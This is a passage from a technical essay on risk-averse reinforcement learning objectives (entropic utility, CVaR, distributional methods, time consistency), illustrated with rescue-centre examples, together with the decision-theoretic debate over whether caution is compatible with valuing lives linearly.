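Osogami shows the same reversal with two possible bills, at β = 0.001 per dollar and a discount factor of 0.92 per year. The first is a 30% chance of owing $1,000 in one year, and the second is a 10% chance of owing $2,000 in two years. Today the first is equivalent to a sure cost of $373 and the second to $367, so the agent prefers the second. Just before the first year ends, the figures are about $415 and $425, so the agent prefers the first even though it has learned nothing new.

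Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work through an example from Jaquette (1976) that shows what the best plan looks like. In each round, the agent chooses between two gambles. The risky one pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the cautious one pays 1 with 90% probability and 5 otherwise. The risky gamble has the higher average payoff, 2 compared with 1.4. β is 1, and each round counts a quarter as much as the one before.

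The best plan is to take the cautious gamble in the first round and the risky one in every later round, because the agent prefers the risky gamble once its effective coefficient is below 0.456. This plan has a certainty equivalent of 1.64, compared with 1.53 for always taking the cautious gamble and 1.21 for always taking the risky one. Jaquette proved that when the number of states is finite, the best plan eventually follows one fixed rule.

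A designer who discounts future lives has chosen to count them for less. Discounting also makes the agent less cautious about risk to those lives, which the designer may not have intended.

### Getting one rule for every date

One response is to keep the objective and search only among stationary policies, which use the same rule at every date. In Jaquette's example, the best stationary policy is always cautious and falls 0.11 short of the best plan. This policy is simple to use, but solving the ordinary backward equation no longer yields it.

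The other response changes the objective. The recursive entropic objective applies the risk measure afresh at each step, to the value of the next state, and discounts afterwards:

V(s) = max over actions of { r + γ × CE_β(V(s′)) }

The agent now uses the full β at every date, so one fixed rule is optimal and stays optimal as time passes. In Jaquette's example, that rule is again to choose the cautious gamble every time. Without discounting, the recursive objective is identical to the original one.

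The drawback is that the score now depends on when the agent learns the outcome, as well as on how likely each total is. Suppose β = 0.481, γ = 0.9, and a rescue two steps away will save either three people or nobody, with equal probability. The prospect is worth 0.85 lives if the agent will learn the result one step from now, but 0.81 if it has to wait until the rescue itself. The people at the accident have the same chances either way, so it is hard to see why the centre should care when the agent finds out.

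Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, defend the recursive form by arguing that it discourages an agent from entering dangerous states at any step. An objective based on the total may allow such visits as long as the risk of the whole run is under control. They accept that the recursive form can be too conservative for some applications.

The discounted total and the recursive objective are easy to confuse. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) presents two algorithms that are meant to find the best stationary policy for the discounted total. The algorithms converge, but they solve the recursive equation and so optimise the recursive objective. The proof that the two objectives agree fails in general. In Jaquette's example, always being cautious scores 1.53 on the discounted total but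 1.47 on the recursive equation.

Their numerical example also shows that a coefficient that looks small can have a strong effect. At each step the agent can play safe and earn nothing, or earn 1 point at a 1% risk of falling into a state where it loses 10 points per step forever. With γ = 0.9, that is a discounted loss of 100. A risk-neutral agent takes the risk. At a coefficient of 0.1, the risky action is worth −47.6 and the safe one 0, because a loss of 100 enters the average as e^10, or about 22,000.

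Su and colleagues propose dropping discounting. A risk-neutral designer can treat the discount factor γ as the chance that a task continues, and the best policy is the same as if the task might end at each step. They show that this equivalence doesn't hold for risk-averse agents. If the designer models the ending explicitly and adds up rewards without discounting, one fixed policy is optimal again.

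Their result requires every policy to reach an end eventually, and even then the score can be minus infinity. For example, a task that loses 1 point per step and continues with 90% probability after each step loses 10 points on average. Once β exceeds about 0.105, the exponential penalty on long runs grows faster than their probability shrinks, and the agent would accept any certain finite loss to avoid starting the task.

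### Why training is unstable

An agent that learns from experience has to estimate these averages from samples. If it works with certainty equivalents, it has to take the logarithm of an average, so estimates based on single samples are biased. Working with the exponentials directly removes the bias but produces extreme numbers. A return of 200 at β = 1 becomes e^(−200), or about 10^(−87), which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

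*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) demonstrates the problem on CartPole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. The estimated values and gradients were almost zero for cautious agents, which left them little to learn from, and became extremely large for risk-seeking agents. Direct training found an optimal policy at only one of the four settings of β. In a separate test, the agent had to cross a 10 × 10 grid while avoiding a cliff. Setting β to 10 produced values so extreme that the agent could not reach its destination, even without a neural network.

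The method trains a network to output the logarithm of the exponential value. It also rescales the gradients within each batch and clips them. With these changes, the agent learned an optimal CartPole policy at all four settings.

They then tested the method on three robots (Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant) in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They added random noise with an average of zero to the reward in part of each environment. Over ten seeds, the cautious agents mostly kept out of the noisy regions and earned average returns comparable to those of other risk-averse methods. The agents outperformed the earlier exponential method on every robot.

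The test is easy in one respect, because the reward counted speed in either direction and a robot could avoid the noise by running the other way. The experiment shows that the agents can detect and avoid variance, but gives little evidence of how much average return they would give up to do so. Granados and Pacheco also warn that their fixes may not be enough in every setting and that β needs tuning for each task. Their theory covers episodes without discounting, whereas the algorithm they run discounts the next step's value, which brings in the recursive objective.

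### How much data caution needs

Even with stable arithmetic, an agent can need a lot of data. Suppose a disaster happens once in 22,000 runs and β times the loss is 10. The disaster then contributes as much to the average inside the logarithm as all the ordinary runs combined. An agent that has to discover whether a policy carries such a risk needs about 22,000 runs to see the disaster once.

Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, make this precise for fixed-length, undiscounted tasks in which the agent learns from ordinary episodes. On the hardest of these tasks, the number of episodes needed grows like e^(βG), where G is the largest total reward possible in an episode. They also give an algorithm that needs only about that many episodes when the required accuracy is high.

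For the recursive objective, Mortensen and Talebi proved that the number of samples needed must grow at least as fast as e^(β/(1−γ)) in the worst case, but their guarantee for their own algorithm grew as e^(2β/(1−γ)). Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, removed the factor of 2 from the exponent by analysing the same algorithm more carefully. At β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this cuts the exponential part of the guarantee from about 485 million to 22,000. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a smaller factor, which grows as a power of 1/(1−γ).

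Both results assume a finite number of states, rewards between 0 and 1, and a simulator that the agent can query from any state. A rescue service is more likely to have a fixed set of records than such a simulator. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) proves the first upper and lower bounds for learning from fixed data that cover both cautious and risk-seeking agents, and these bounds still contain the exponential term. The records must also include enough examples of the situations and actions that the best policy would lead to.

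With at most one life at stake per step, β = 0.481 and γ = 0.99, the exponential factor is about 10^21. No rescue service will ever have that many records, so a centre this cautious over such a long horizon might have to rely on assumptions about disasters that nobody has observed. Real tasks may be far easier than the worst case, though.

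## What does learning the whole distribution of returns add?

CVaR and exponential utility each reduce the distribution of returns to one number. Distributional reinforcement learning learns the whole distribution for every state and action, instead of only its average. A designer who has the distribution for a given policy can calculate that policy's CVaR at every α and its certainty equivalent at every β. Finding the policy that does best on such a measure is much harder, and knowing the distributions doesn't solve that problem.

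### The distributional Bellman equation

The ordinary Bellman equation links the average return from one state to the averages from the states that can follow it. The distributional version links the random returns themselves:

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γ × Z(S′, A′)

Z(s, a) is the random return from taking action a in state s, R is the immediate reward, and S′ and A′ are the next state and action. The sign =ᴰ means that both sides have the same distribution. To apply the equation, an algorithm takes the distribution for each possible next state, shrinks it by γ and shifts it by the reward. It then mixes the results, weighting each by the probability of its next state.

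Suppose a rescue team's day begins with a coin toss. On heads, the team saves 10 people and the day ends. On tails, it has saved nobody yet and must choose between saving one person for certain at Accident 1 and a 50% chance of saving three at Accident 2. If the team plans to gamble after tails, its return from that point is 0 or 3 with equal probability. Combining this with the outcome for heads gives the distribution for the whole day: a 50% chance of saving 10 people, a 25% chance of saving three and a 25% chance of saving nobody.

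Bellemare, Dabney and Munos proved in 2017 that, for a fixed policy and γ below 1, repeating this calculation brings any initial guess closer to the true distributions. When the agent also improves its policy as it learns, the averages still converge but the distributions may not, because two policies with the same average return can have different distributions.

### Bins and quantiles

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) point out in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that the number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A practical algorithm therefore has to approximate the distribution.

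Bellemare, Dabney and Munos's agent, C51, spreads probability over 51 fixed bins, which are evenly spaced returns that the designer chooses in advance. When a return falls between two bins, C51 splits its probability between them so that the average stays the same, but the split can distort the tail. With bins at 0, 5 and 10, a return of 3 becomes a 40% chance of 0 and a 60% chance of 5. Accident 2 then becomes a 70% chance of saving nobody and a 30% chance of saving five. The average is still 1.5 lives, but the CVaR at α = 0.6 drops from 0.5 to 0.

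QR-DQN, which Dabney and colleagues introduced in 2018, fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. It might describe each action by 100 equally likely values, one for each percentile. It learns these values by quantile regression. At the 5% level, this method penalises an estimate that is too high 19 times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, so the estimate settles where 5% of returns lie below it. The designer doesn't need to know the range of returns beforehand, and the average of the lowest values approximates the CVaR.

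Later that year, Dabney and colleagues introduced implicit quantile networks (IQN), which take the quantile level as an input and can estimate the return at any level. Averaging the network's output over random levels between 0 and α estimates the CVaR. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) notes that the agent must sample this way for every available action, which is impossible when the actions are continuous, like a steering angle. Later methods handle continuous actions by training a separate policy network.

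### Still risk-neutral

C51 and QR-DQN choose the action with the highest average return. A rescue centre that used either one could learn that going to Accident 2 saves nobody half the time, and it would still go there. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues observe that distributional methods typically optimise the expected return. Researchers value these methods largely for reasons other than handling risk, and Marthe and colleagues mention more stable learning and better exploration.

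The agent becomes cautious only when the designer applies a risk measure to the learned distributions. The standard method, which the IQN paper proposed, is to choose, in each state, the action whose future return has the best CVaR. This can still produce a policy with a worse CVaR than another available policy.

### A plan the agent abandons

In the coin-toss example with α = 0.6, if the team plans to gamble after tails, the worst 60% of days consist of the 25% in which it saves nobody, the 25% in which it saves three people, and 10% in which it saves 10. The CVaR is (0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.1 × 10)/0.6 = 2.92 lives. If it plans to take the sure rescue, the CVaR is (0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 10)/0.6 = 2.5 lives.

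| Plan after tails | CVaR before the toss | CVaR once tails has come up |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble at Accident 2 | 2.92 | 0.5 |
| Sure rescue at Accident 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

CVaR is not time-consistent. Before the toss, the agent prefers to gamble. After tails comes up, it recalculates and switches to the sure rescue, although it has learned nothing new about either accident.

The reversal happens because the worst 60% of outcomes changes after the toss. Before the toss, it includes everything that can happen after tails. The agent weights all those outcomes equally, so it compares its options by their averages and prefers 1.5 lives to 1. After tails, the agent considers only the worst 60% of what can still happen, and most of that is the failed gamble.

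An agent that follows the standard method never considers the better plan. It works backwards, chooses the sure rescue at tails, and then calculates a CVaR of 2.5 for the day.

### Neither of two objectives

An objective can apply a risk measure such as CVaR once, to the total return of the whole run, or at each step, as the recursive entropic objective does. The first kind of measure is called static, and the second is called step-by-step, nested or dynamic. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, prove that the standard recipe can fail to find the best policy for either static or step-by-step CVaR.

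In a numerical example of their construction, an agent has two tries at earning 1 point, each try fails with probability 0.7, and α is 0.6. Both tries fail 49% of the time, so together they have a CVaR of (0.6 − 0.49)/0.6 = 0.18 points. If the agent must choose at the outset between the two tries and a sure 0.01 points, it follows the recipe by choosing the tries. But if the offer of 0.01 comes after the first try has failed, the remaining try has a CVaR of 0, so the agent takes the offer. Taking it lowers the CVaR of the whole run from 0.18 to 0.01.

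An agent that maximised static CVaR would choose the tries in both cases. With step-by-step CVaR, the second try is worth 0, which makes the pair worth 0, so the agent would take the 0.01 in both cases. The recipe switches between these choices, so it doesn't consistently maximise either form of CVaR.

Lim and Malik also tested the recipe on three successive choices between a risky reward (mean 1, standard deviation 1) and a safer one (mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.4). When α is above about 0.63, the best fixed rule is to take the risky reward every time, because good and bad luck partly cancel out over three draws. But the recipe took the safer reward at the last step whenever α was below about 0.83.

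On the Atari game *Asterix*, with α = 0.25 and three random seeds, the recipe did worse than a risk-neutral agent on both the average and the CVaR. Lim and Malik caution that longer training might change this result. Still, adding a risk measure to a distributional agent doesn't guarantee better protection against bad outcomes.

### What backward planning can optimise

A backward planner chooses what to do after tails before it plans the rest of the day. This works only if the best choice doesn't depend on what would have happened on heads or on how many people the team has already saved, because the planner doesn't account for either at that point.

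CVaR fails the first requirement. The agent prefers the sure rescue to the gamble, but it prefers the gamble when each is mixed with a 50% chance of saving 10 people. Square-root utility meets the first requirement but fails the second. The agent prefers the sure rescue when the team has saved nobody, but it gambles when the team has already saved one person, because the sure rescue then scores √2 = 1.41 and the gamble scores 0.5 × (√1 + √4) = 1.5.

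Marthe, Garivier and Vernade prove that only the average and exponential utility pass both tests, apart from objectives that rank policies the same way as one of these. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that a continuous objective that passes the mixing test must rank policies by the average of some utility function. Adding the same amount to every outcome must also leave the ranking unchanged, and only linear and exponential utility functions satisfy that.

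The theorem assumes a finite number of steps, no discounting, and an objective that changes continuously with the distribution. It also concerns planning that finds the exact optimum in every environment, so another objective may still work in a particular environment. Quantiles can jump when the distribution changes slightly, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but they fail the mixing test anyway. With discounting, even exponential utility needs a different coefficient at each step.

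The result holds even if the planner keeps the entire distribution at every state. Among continuous objectives, distributional methods without extra memory can therefore exactly optimise only those that older methods already could. A designer who wants CVaR has to give the agent more memory or change the objective.

### Remembering the total so far

The memory can be Bäuerle and Ott's running total. An agent minimising its average shortfall from a target η can use it to track how much of the target remains. In the coin-toss example, the best target is 10 lives, and all 10 remain after tails. The gamble leaves an average shortfall of 8.5 and the sure rescue leaves 9, so the agent gambles as planned. If it had already saved nine people with the same target, it would need to save only one more and would choose the sure rescue.

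Oddly, this consistency means that the agent gambles with the people at the two accidents because the team would have saved 10 others if the coin had landed heads. A defender can reply that the plan gives the best protection over the whole day. The designer still has to justify using a day as the unit, since starting the total after the toss would reverse the choice.

In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) build a general method on the running total, which they call stock. The agent learns a distribution of future returns for each combination of state and stock. When the task has a finite number of steps and no discounting, the method can optimise the average of any utility function. Learning the distribution also lets the agent optimise some objectives that ordinary planning can't, even when the ordinary planner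 has the stock too.

With discounting, multiplying every outcome by the discount factor γ must also leave the ranking unchanged. CVaR meets this condition. For tasks without a fixed end, their proof also requires the score to change only gradually with the return. To show what can go wrong otherwise, they describe an agent whose only goal is a return above zero. At each step, it can collect 1 point and finish, or wait. Discounting makes a later point worth less but still more than zero, so waiting one more step never seems to do any harm, and the agent may wait forever.

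They also built a neural-network agent on these principles and tested it on the game *Pong*. A single trained agent could aim for different final scores depending on its starting stock.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) extends the method to other forms of discounting, such as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward k steps away counts for 1/(1 + k). The agent then has to track the time as well as its running total, and the basic method needs a known final step. In one example, a risk-neutral agent on a grid chooses among six targets. With γ = 0.8, it heads for a target four moves away that offers an even chance of 70 points or nothing. Under hyperbolic discounting, it switches to one two moves away that offers an even chance of 40 or nothing.

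A cautious agent with an entropic risk measure at β = 1.5 switches in the other direction, from a sure 20 points eight moves away to an even chance of 40 or 30 points twelve moves away. Hyperbolic discounting is steeper than γ = 0.8 at first and shallower later, so it makes near gambles more attractive to the other agent and distant, fairly safe payoffs more attractive to the cautious one. So the same change in discounting can have opposite effects on agents with different attitudes to risk.

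### What the memory costs

A running total can take any value, so adding one gives even a small task infinitely many states. Muni and colleagues also found that repeated updates with Bäuerle and Ott's original equation reach the right answer only from a narrow class of starting guesses. The equation's only bounded solution is zero everywhere, which gives the agent no guidance. The step-by-step rewards that Muni and colleagues use avoid this problem.

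Lim and Malik's own method needs less storage because it keeps one distribution for each state and action, whatever the running total. The agent chooses its first action by CVaR, takes that action's α-quantile as its target, and subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives. At each later step, it picks the action with the smallest average shortfall from the remaining target. They tested the method on deciding when to exercise stock options in ten large US companies, using price data from 2016 to 2019. It beat the standard recipe across CVaR levels, with the largest gaps at low α, although they tested each policy on only ten episodes of real prices. Their proofs cover only cases in which the best policy doesn't need the running total, and they leave open whether learning always converges.

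Another idea is to track the risk level instead of the total. In the coin-toss example, the worst 60% of days contain all the tails days and a fifth of the heads days. The agent should act with α = 1 after tails, which makes it risk-neutral, and with α = 0.2 after heads. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, the 2015 paper that introduced the adversary with a budget, used this idea for planning. According to Muni and colleagues, later work showed that this method can miss the best policy. Chávez and Li add in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) that the method's equations are valid only for evaluating a fixed policy.

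A designer can also avoid the extra memory by using exponential utility as a stand-in for CVaR. In a 2025 paper on entropic planning, Marthe and colleagues compute the best policy for every β, then search this set for one with a good CVaR. In the coin-toss example, the set contains the gamble for β below 0.481 and the sure rescue for β above it, and the gamble has the better CVaR at α = 0.6. The method is only an approximation in general, because the policy with the best CVaR may depend on the running total and so not be in the set.

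### Applying the measure afresh

The other option is to change the objective to step-by-step CVaR. In the coin-toss example, the agent values tails at 1 life and the whole day at 2.5, and it chooses the sure rescue both in advance and when the time comes. It never needs to remember its total, but it gives up 0.42 lives by the static measure.

Caution can also compound over a series of steps. Suppose a team attempts ten independent rescues, each with an even chance of saving one person. It saves five people on average, and the static CVaR at α = 0.6 is 3.97 lives. Applying CVaR at each step instead gives a value of 0.17 lives per rescue and 1.67 for all ten. The adversary's budget is renewed at every step, so over the ten rescues it can multiply the probability of the worst sequence by up to (1/0.6)¹⁰, or about 165, compared with a factor of 1.67 under the static measure.

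Lim and Malik point out that step-by-step CVaR can be less cautious than static CVaR. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of reaching an accident and, once there, an 80% chance of saving three people. The mission fails 60% of the time, so its static CVaR at α = 0.6 is 0. The step-by-step calculation gives a score of 2 lives when the team arrives and 0.33 at the start. A mission with a single 40% chance of saving three people has the same distribution of lives saved, but its step-by-step score is 0. The step-by-step score therefore depends on how the designer divides the task into steps, which makes it hard to explain what a given α means for the people who need rescuing.

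### Estimating outcomes that almost never happen

The methods so far assume that the agent has the right return distributions. But a cautious agent's choices depend most on the worst outcomes, which approximations and limited data capture least well.

Some of the error comes from representing the distribution with a finite number of quantiles. An agent with 100 equally spaced quantiles, the number Lim and Malik used, places the lowest one at the 0.5% level. The return from a disaster with a 0.4% probability therefore doesn't appear among the quantiles, even if the agent has enough data to estimate them exactly.

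Errors also build up as the agent works backwards. For a fixed policy, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade bound the resulting error in CVaR by H × Δ/(2Nα), where H is the number of steps, Δ is the range of possible returns and N is the number of quantiles. For ten steps with up to one life at stake in each, 100 quantiles and α = 0.05, the bound is 10 lives, which is uninformative because it equals the entire range. Lowering it to 0.1 lives would take 10,000 quantiles. In their test on a chain of 70 steps, the error grew with the square of the length, as predicted, but stayed well below the bound.

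The agent usually has to estimate the environment's probabilities as well. Chávez and Li derive a general bound on the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy for a static risk measure, given a simulator that the agent can query from any state. The bound grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of steps and the square of the scoring function's steepest slope. For CVaR, this slope is 1/α, so lowering α from 1 to 0.05 multiplies the bound by 400. An analysis specific to CVaR could give a smaller bound. But the general bound still grows far more slowly with task length than the number of samples required for the entropic measure, which grows exponentially.

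When there is too little data on the tail, the remaining option is to extrapolate. Suppose a service has records of 1,000 missions. More than 10 people died in 50 of them, and the death toll in those 50 exceeded 10 by four on average. The service wants to know the average number of deaths in the worst 0.1% of missions, but it has only one record that extreme. With a threshold of 10 deaths, the threshold model from *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* gives about 30 deaths if the tail falls off exponentially, and about 52 for the same average excess if the tail is heavier, with a shape parameter of 0.4. Fifty missions may be too few to tell the two shapes apart.

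Lowering the threshold would include more missions, but their losses might follow a different pattern from the extreme losses. The algorithm therefore tests possible thresholds and uses the ordinary CVaR estimate if none gives an acceptable fit. In simulated financial hedging, agents trained this way behaved much like ordinary CVaR agents in normal conditions and lost less in extreme scenarios, at every training sample size tested.

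## Can a risk-averse objective keep linear valuation of lives?

On average, a rescue centre that goes to Accident 1 saves half a life less than one that goes to Accident 2. Philosophers and economists disagree about what the centre's utility function measures, and the answer determines whether the centre can choose Accident 1 and still count every life equally.

### What utility measures

On the reading that Thoma calls substantive or realist, utility measures value itself, so expected utility theory tells an agent to maximise average value. If saving three people is worth exactly three times as much as saving one, the centre must take the gamble. It may be cautious only if it values each additional life saved less than the one before.

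On the formal or constructivist reading, a utility function is just a curve that represents an agent's preferences between gambles, provided those preferences are consistent. If a centre prefers Accident 1, its curve flattens, but the flattening only describes that preference and doesn't explain it. So the centre can still hold that all lives are equally valuable. Thoma notes that this reading is popular among economists, while AI designers and many moral philosophers assume the substantive one.

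Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* describes two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip for $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but he wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory gives both of them a utility curve that flattens as the amount of money grows. This curve misdescribes Bob if utility measures how much he wants the money, as realists hold. Constructivists can accept it because they use utility only to represent his preferences between options.

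The cautious rescue centre is supposed to be like Bob. A sceptic will ask whether Bob differs from Alice in anything except what he says about himself.

### Measuring value without gambles

Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, try to separate the two attitudes formally. Suppose someone is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight oranges or none. The gamble averages four oranges, so this person is risk-averse by the standard definition. But suppose they also value going from none to three exactly as much as going from three to eight. Three oranges are halfway in value between none and eight, so their indifference involves no caution. Dyer and Sarin call such a person relatively risk-neutral.

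They give each person two functions. The value function v measures strength of preference, so that equal differences in v are changes that matter equally. The utility function u represents choices between gambles. The curvature of each can be written as

m(x) = −v″(x)/v′(x) and a(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x)

Here m measures how quickly extra units lose value. The other measure, a, is what economists normally call risk aversion, and it combines diminishing value with caution. A person is relatively risk-averse when a is larger than m.

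If v is linear, m is zero and all the curvature in u comes from caution. With exponential utility, a equals β everywhere. Dyer and Sarin list a linear v with constant risk aversion as a combination their framework allows. They also mention Bell and Raiffa's argument that a rational person's u should always be an exponential or linear function of v. For someone who values lives linearly, u would then be exponential or linear in the number of lives.

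In Accident 2, saving 1.5 lives is halfway in value between saving nobody and saving three people. At β = 0.481, the certainty equivalent is 1 life. Dyer and Sarin call this difference of half a life a relative risk premium, and none of it comes from valuing the third person less.

Measuring v is difficult. Inferring it from choices between gambles assumes that v and u are the same, which is the point in dispute. Another method is to ask how much a person would pay to exchange one outcome for another. This works only if the values of lives and money are additive, meaning that the value of a change in one doesn't depend on the level of the other. The last method is introspection, but Dyer and Sarin concede that no observed choice can verify the answers.

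A designer's job is easier than that of an economist studying a stranger, because the designer writes v down and the economist has to infer it. Anyone can then check the system's v by giving it choices without uncertainty, like the helicopter decision in the first section. If the system will give up as much to save the thirtieth person as the first, it values lives linearly in the only sense that an objective function can.

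### Bending the probabilities

In 1987 the economist Menahem Yaari proposed a mirror image of expected utility theory, which he called the dual theory of choice under risk. It leaves outcomes alone and bends their probabilities. In the summary by the Experimental Economics Center (2006), the value of a gamble is

∫ f(G(t)) dt

where G(t) is the probability that the outcome exceeds t, and f is a continuous function that never decreases. Take f to run from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. With f(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary average. In Accident 2, the probability of saving more than t people is 0.5 for every t from 0 up to 3, so the gamble is worth 3 × f(0.5). Tripling the number of people triples the value, and any f(0.5) below 1/3 sends the centre to Accident 1.

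Yaari reached this formula by replacing one standard axiom, independence. Independence requires that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options not reverse their order, a test that CVaR failed in the coin-toss example. Yaari's dual axiom mixes outcomes instead of probabilities, by lining up the outcomes of two options from worst to best and averaging them percentile by percentile.

For example, suppose another mission has an even chance of saving 10 people or nobody. Averaging it with the sure rescue gives an even chance of 0.5 or 5.5 lives, and averaging it with Accident 2 gives an even chance of 0 or 6.5. Under the dual axiom, a centre that prefers the sure rescue to Accident 2 must also prefer the first mixture to the second. CVaR at α = 0.7 satisfies this condition, since it assigns values of 1 and 0.86 lives to the original options and 1.93 and 1.86 to the mixtures.

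CVaR passes because it is a special case of Yaari's theory. Among the worst fraction α of outcomes, the share in which more than t people survive is (G(t) − (1 − α))/α, or zero if that is negative. Adding up these shares over all t gives the average number of survivors in the tail, which is the CVaR. So CVaR is Yaari's formula with

f(p) = max{0, (p − (1 − α))/α}

At α = 0.75, this function is zero up to p = 0.25 and then rises in a straight line to 1. It gives f(0.5) = 1/3, which is why the centre is indifferent between the two accidents at that level.

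Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility uses the same formula but allows a curved utility function as well. With more than two outcomes, each step up from the worst is weighted by f of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose a mission has a 50% chance of saving one person, a 25% chance of saving two and a 25% chance of saving four. With f(p) = p² and linear utility, it is worth

1 + 0.5² × 1 + 0.25² × 2 = 1.375 lives

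compared with an average of 2. Buchak argues that f represents neither a belief nor a desire. It represents how an agent goes about pursuing its ends, and in particular how much it will risk something worse for a chance of something better.

Buchak requires f to be strictly increasing because, as Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, an agent that gives some outcome zero weight can be indifferent between two gambles that differ only in that outcome, even when one gamble's is better. CVaR's f is flat at first, which is why CVaR gave no weight to the three million people. CVaR therefore fits Yaari's theory but is only a limiting case of Buchak's, while squared probabilities fit both.

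One argument for weighting probabilities comes from a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which Buchak discusses. Suppose someone turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they are. If this is due only to a concave utility curve, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning money, however large the possible gain. Exponential utility has this problem because its risk aversion stays the same as the total grows. Someone with linear utility and squared probabilities would also turn down the small bet, but would accept the large one if the possible gain exceeded $3,000.

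### Two defences of the orthodox view

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome describes Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one option is better than another exactly when it has more expected goodness. If this is right, nobody can reasonably be risk-averse about lives while valuing them linearly. Broome is inclined to accept the hypothesis because he doubts that amounts of goodness mean anything apart from how we weigh them against each other, and one of the main ways we weigh them is by choosing under uncertainty. On this view, someone who prefers Accident 1 shows that going from one survivor to three matters less to them than going from none to one.

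A defender of pure caution can reply that choices made without uncertainty are also evidence of how someone values goods. By paying the same for each additional rescue, the centre has shown that it values each one equally, and it is unclear why its choices between gambles should override that evidence. People also have independent moral grounds for believing that lives have equal value, which they don't have for oranges.

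*Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* gives conditions under which utility can be read as strength of preference. The two sides disagree about the key condition, which is that how much a difference matters in one state of the world must not depend on what would happen in another. Squaring probabilities violates this condition. If a coin decides between two outcomes, one extra survivor on heads adds 0.75 to the score when tails would save 10 people, but only 0.25 when tails would save nobody. An orthodox theorist will object that the extra person's life is worth the same either way. Buchak would agree, but reply that raising the guaranteed minimum does more for a cautious agent's aims than raising the maximum.

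Richard Pettigrew explains Buchak's theory in the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality* and later defended orthodox expected utility theory in *Risk, Rationality and Expected Utility Theory* (2015). He argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate the preferences Buchak's theory allows if the descriptions of outcomes include the risks that led to them. Saving nobody after turning down a sure rescue would then be a different outcome from saving nobody when no rescue was possible.

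Redescribing the outcomes works here, but it is an awkward way to design a rescue centre. To make the centre prefer Accident 1, the designer would have to score a failed gamble below −1, as if more than one additional person had died. The objective would then no longer be linear in lives, because it would also count something like regret. Buchak thinks redescribing outcomes fails as a general strategy.

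Pettigrew also argues that the value of an option should be an estimate of the utility it will produce, and that the right estimate is the average. Easwaran offers a way to resist this argument, because he regards the idea that an option's score estimates its outcome as a convenience. For him, the scores need to rank options sensibly and never rank an option above one that is better at every level of probability. Both averages and Buchak's weights meet that requirement.

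The two defences show that someone who wants both linear valuation and caution must give up either the substantive reading of utility or maximising its average. I don't think either defence shows that linear valuation and caution are inconsistent.

### Multiplying the stakes

An objective that values sure outcomes linearly can still treat large and small gambles differently, but CVaR treats them alike. If the numbers of lives in the rescue choice were ten times larger, the centre could save 10 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 30. Under CVaR, both options would be worth ten times as much as before, so the threshold would stay at α = 0.75. Any objective that fits Yaari's formula is scale-invariant in this way.

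Exponential utility is not. With β = 0.1 per life:

- An even chance of saving three people is worth 1.39 lives, so the centre prefers it to one sure rescue.
- An even chance of saving 30 people is worth 6.45 lives, so the centre prefers 10 sure rescues.

The switch comes between 4 against 12 and 5 against 15. At this β, the utility curve is nearly straight over the small gamble but bends sharply over the large one. An additional life adds 74% as much utility after three rescues as at the start, but only 5% as much after 30.

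Whether this is a fault depends on why the designer wants caution. If 30 lives matter exactly ten times as much as three, the larger choice seems to be the smaller one scaled up, and it is hard to see why the answer should change. But someone might reasonably want more caution when a village is at risk than when three people are. Exponential utility expresses that attitude, although β alone then sets both how cautious the centre is and how fast its caution grows with the stakes.

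### What the theorem of Kupper and Schachermayer rules out

A designer might hope for an objective that is cautious, scale-invariant and time-consistent. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove a theorem that makes this very difficult. Put in terms of certainty equivalents, its conditions are:

- **Cash invariance.** Adding an amount that is already known raises the certainty equivalent by exactly that amount, and a sure zero is worth zero.
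- **Monotonicity.** If one gamble does at least as well as another in every case, it is worth at least as much.
- **Law invariance.** At the start, the value of a gamble depends only on the probability distribution of its final outcome.
- **Time consistency.** Replacing a gamble with the certainty equivalent it will have at a later date doesn't change its value today.
- **Relevance.** Any chance of a loss, however small, makes an otherwise neutral prospect worth less than zero.

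The theorem covers bounded outcomes in a setting where new randomness arrives at every date. Under these conditions, the only possible objective is the entropic risk measure, the certainty equivalent of exponential utility. Its coefficient can be negative (risk-seeking), zero (the average) or infinite (the worst case).

The proof imitates any gamble with a long enough series of tiny coin flips, stopped at the right moments. Law invariance and cash invariance ensure that a flip of a given size always has the same value, whenever it happens and whatever the total so far. Exponential utility gives the flip that same value for some β. Time consistency allows the agent to value the series one flip at a time, so the whole gamble must also have the value that exponential utility gives it at that β.

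Scale invariance then eliminates almost everything that is left. For the entropic measure,
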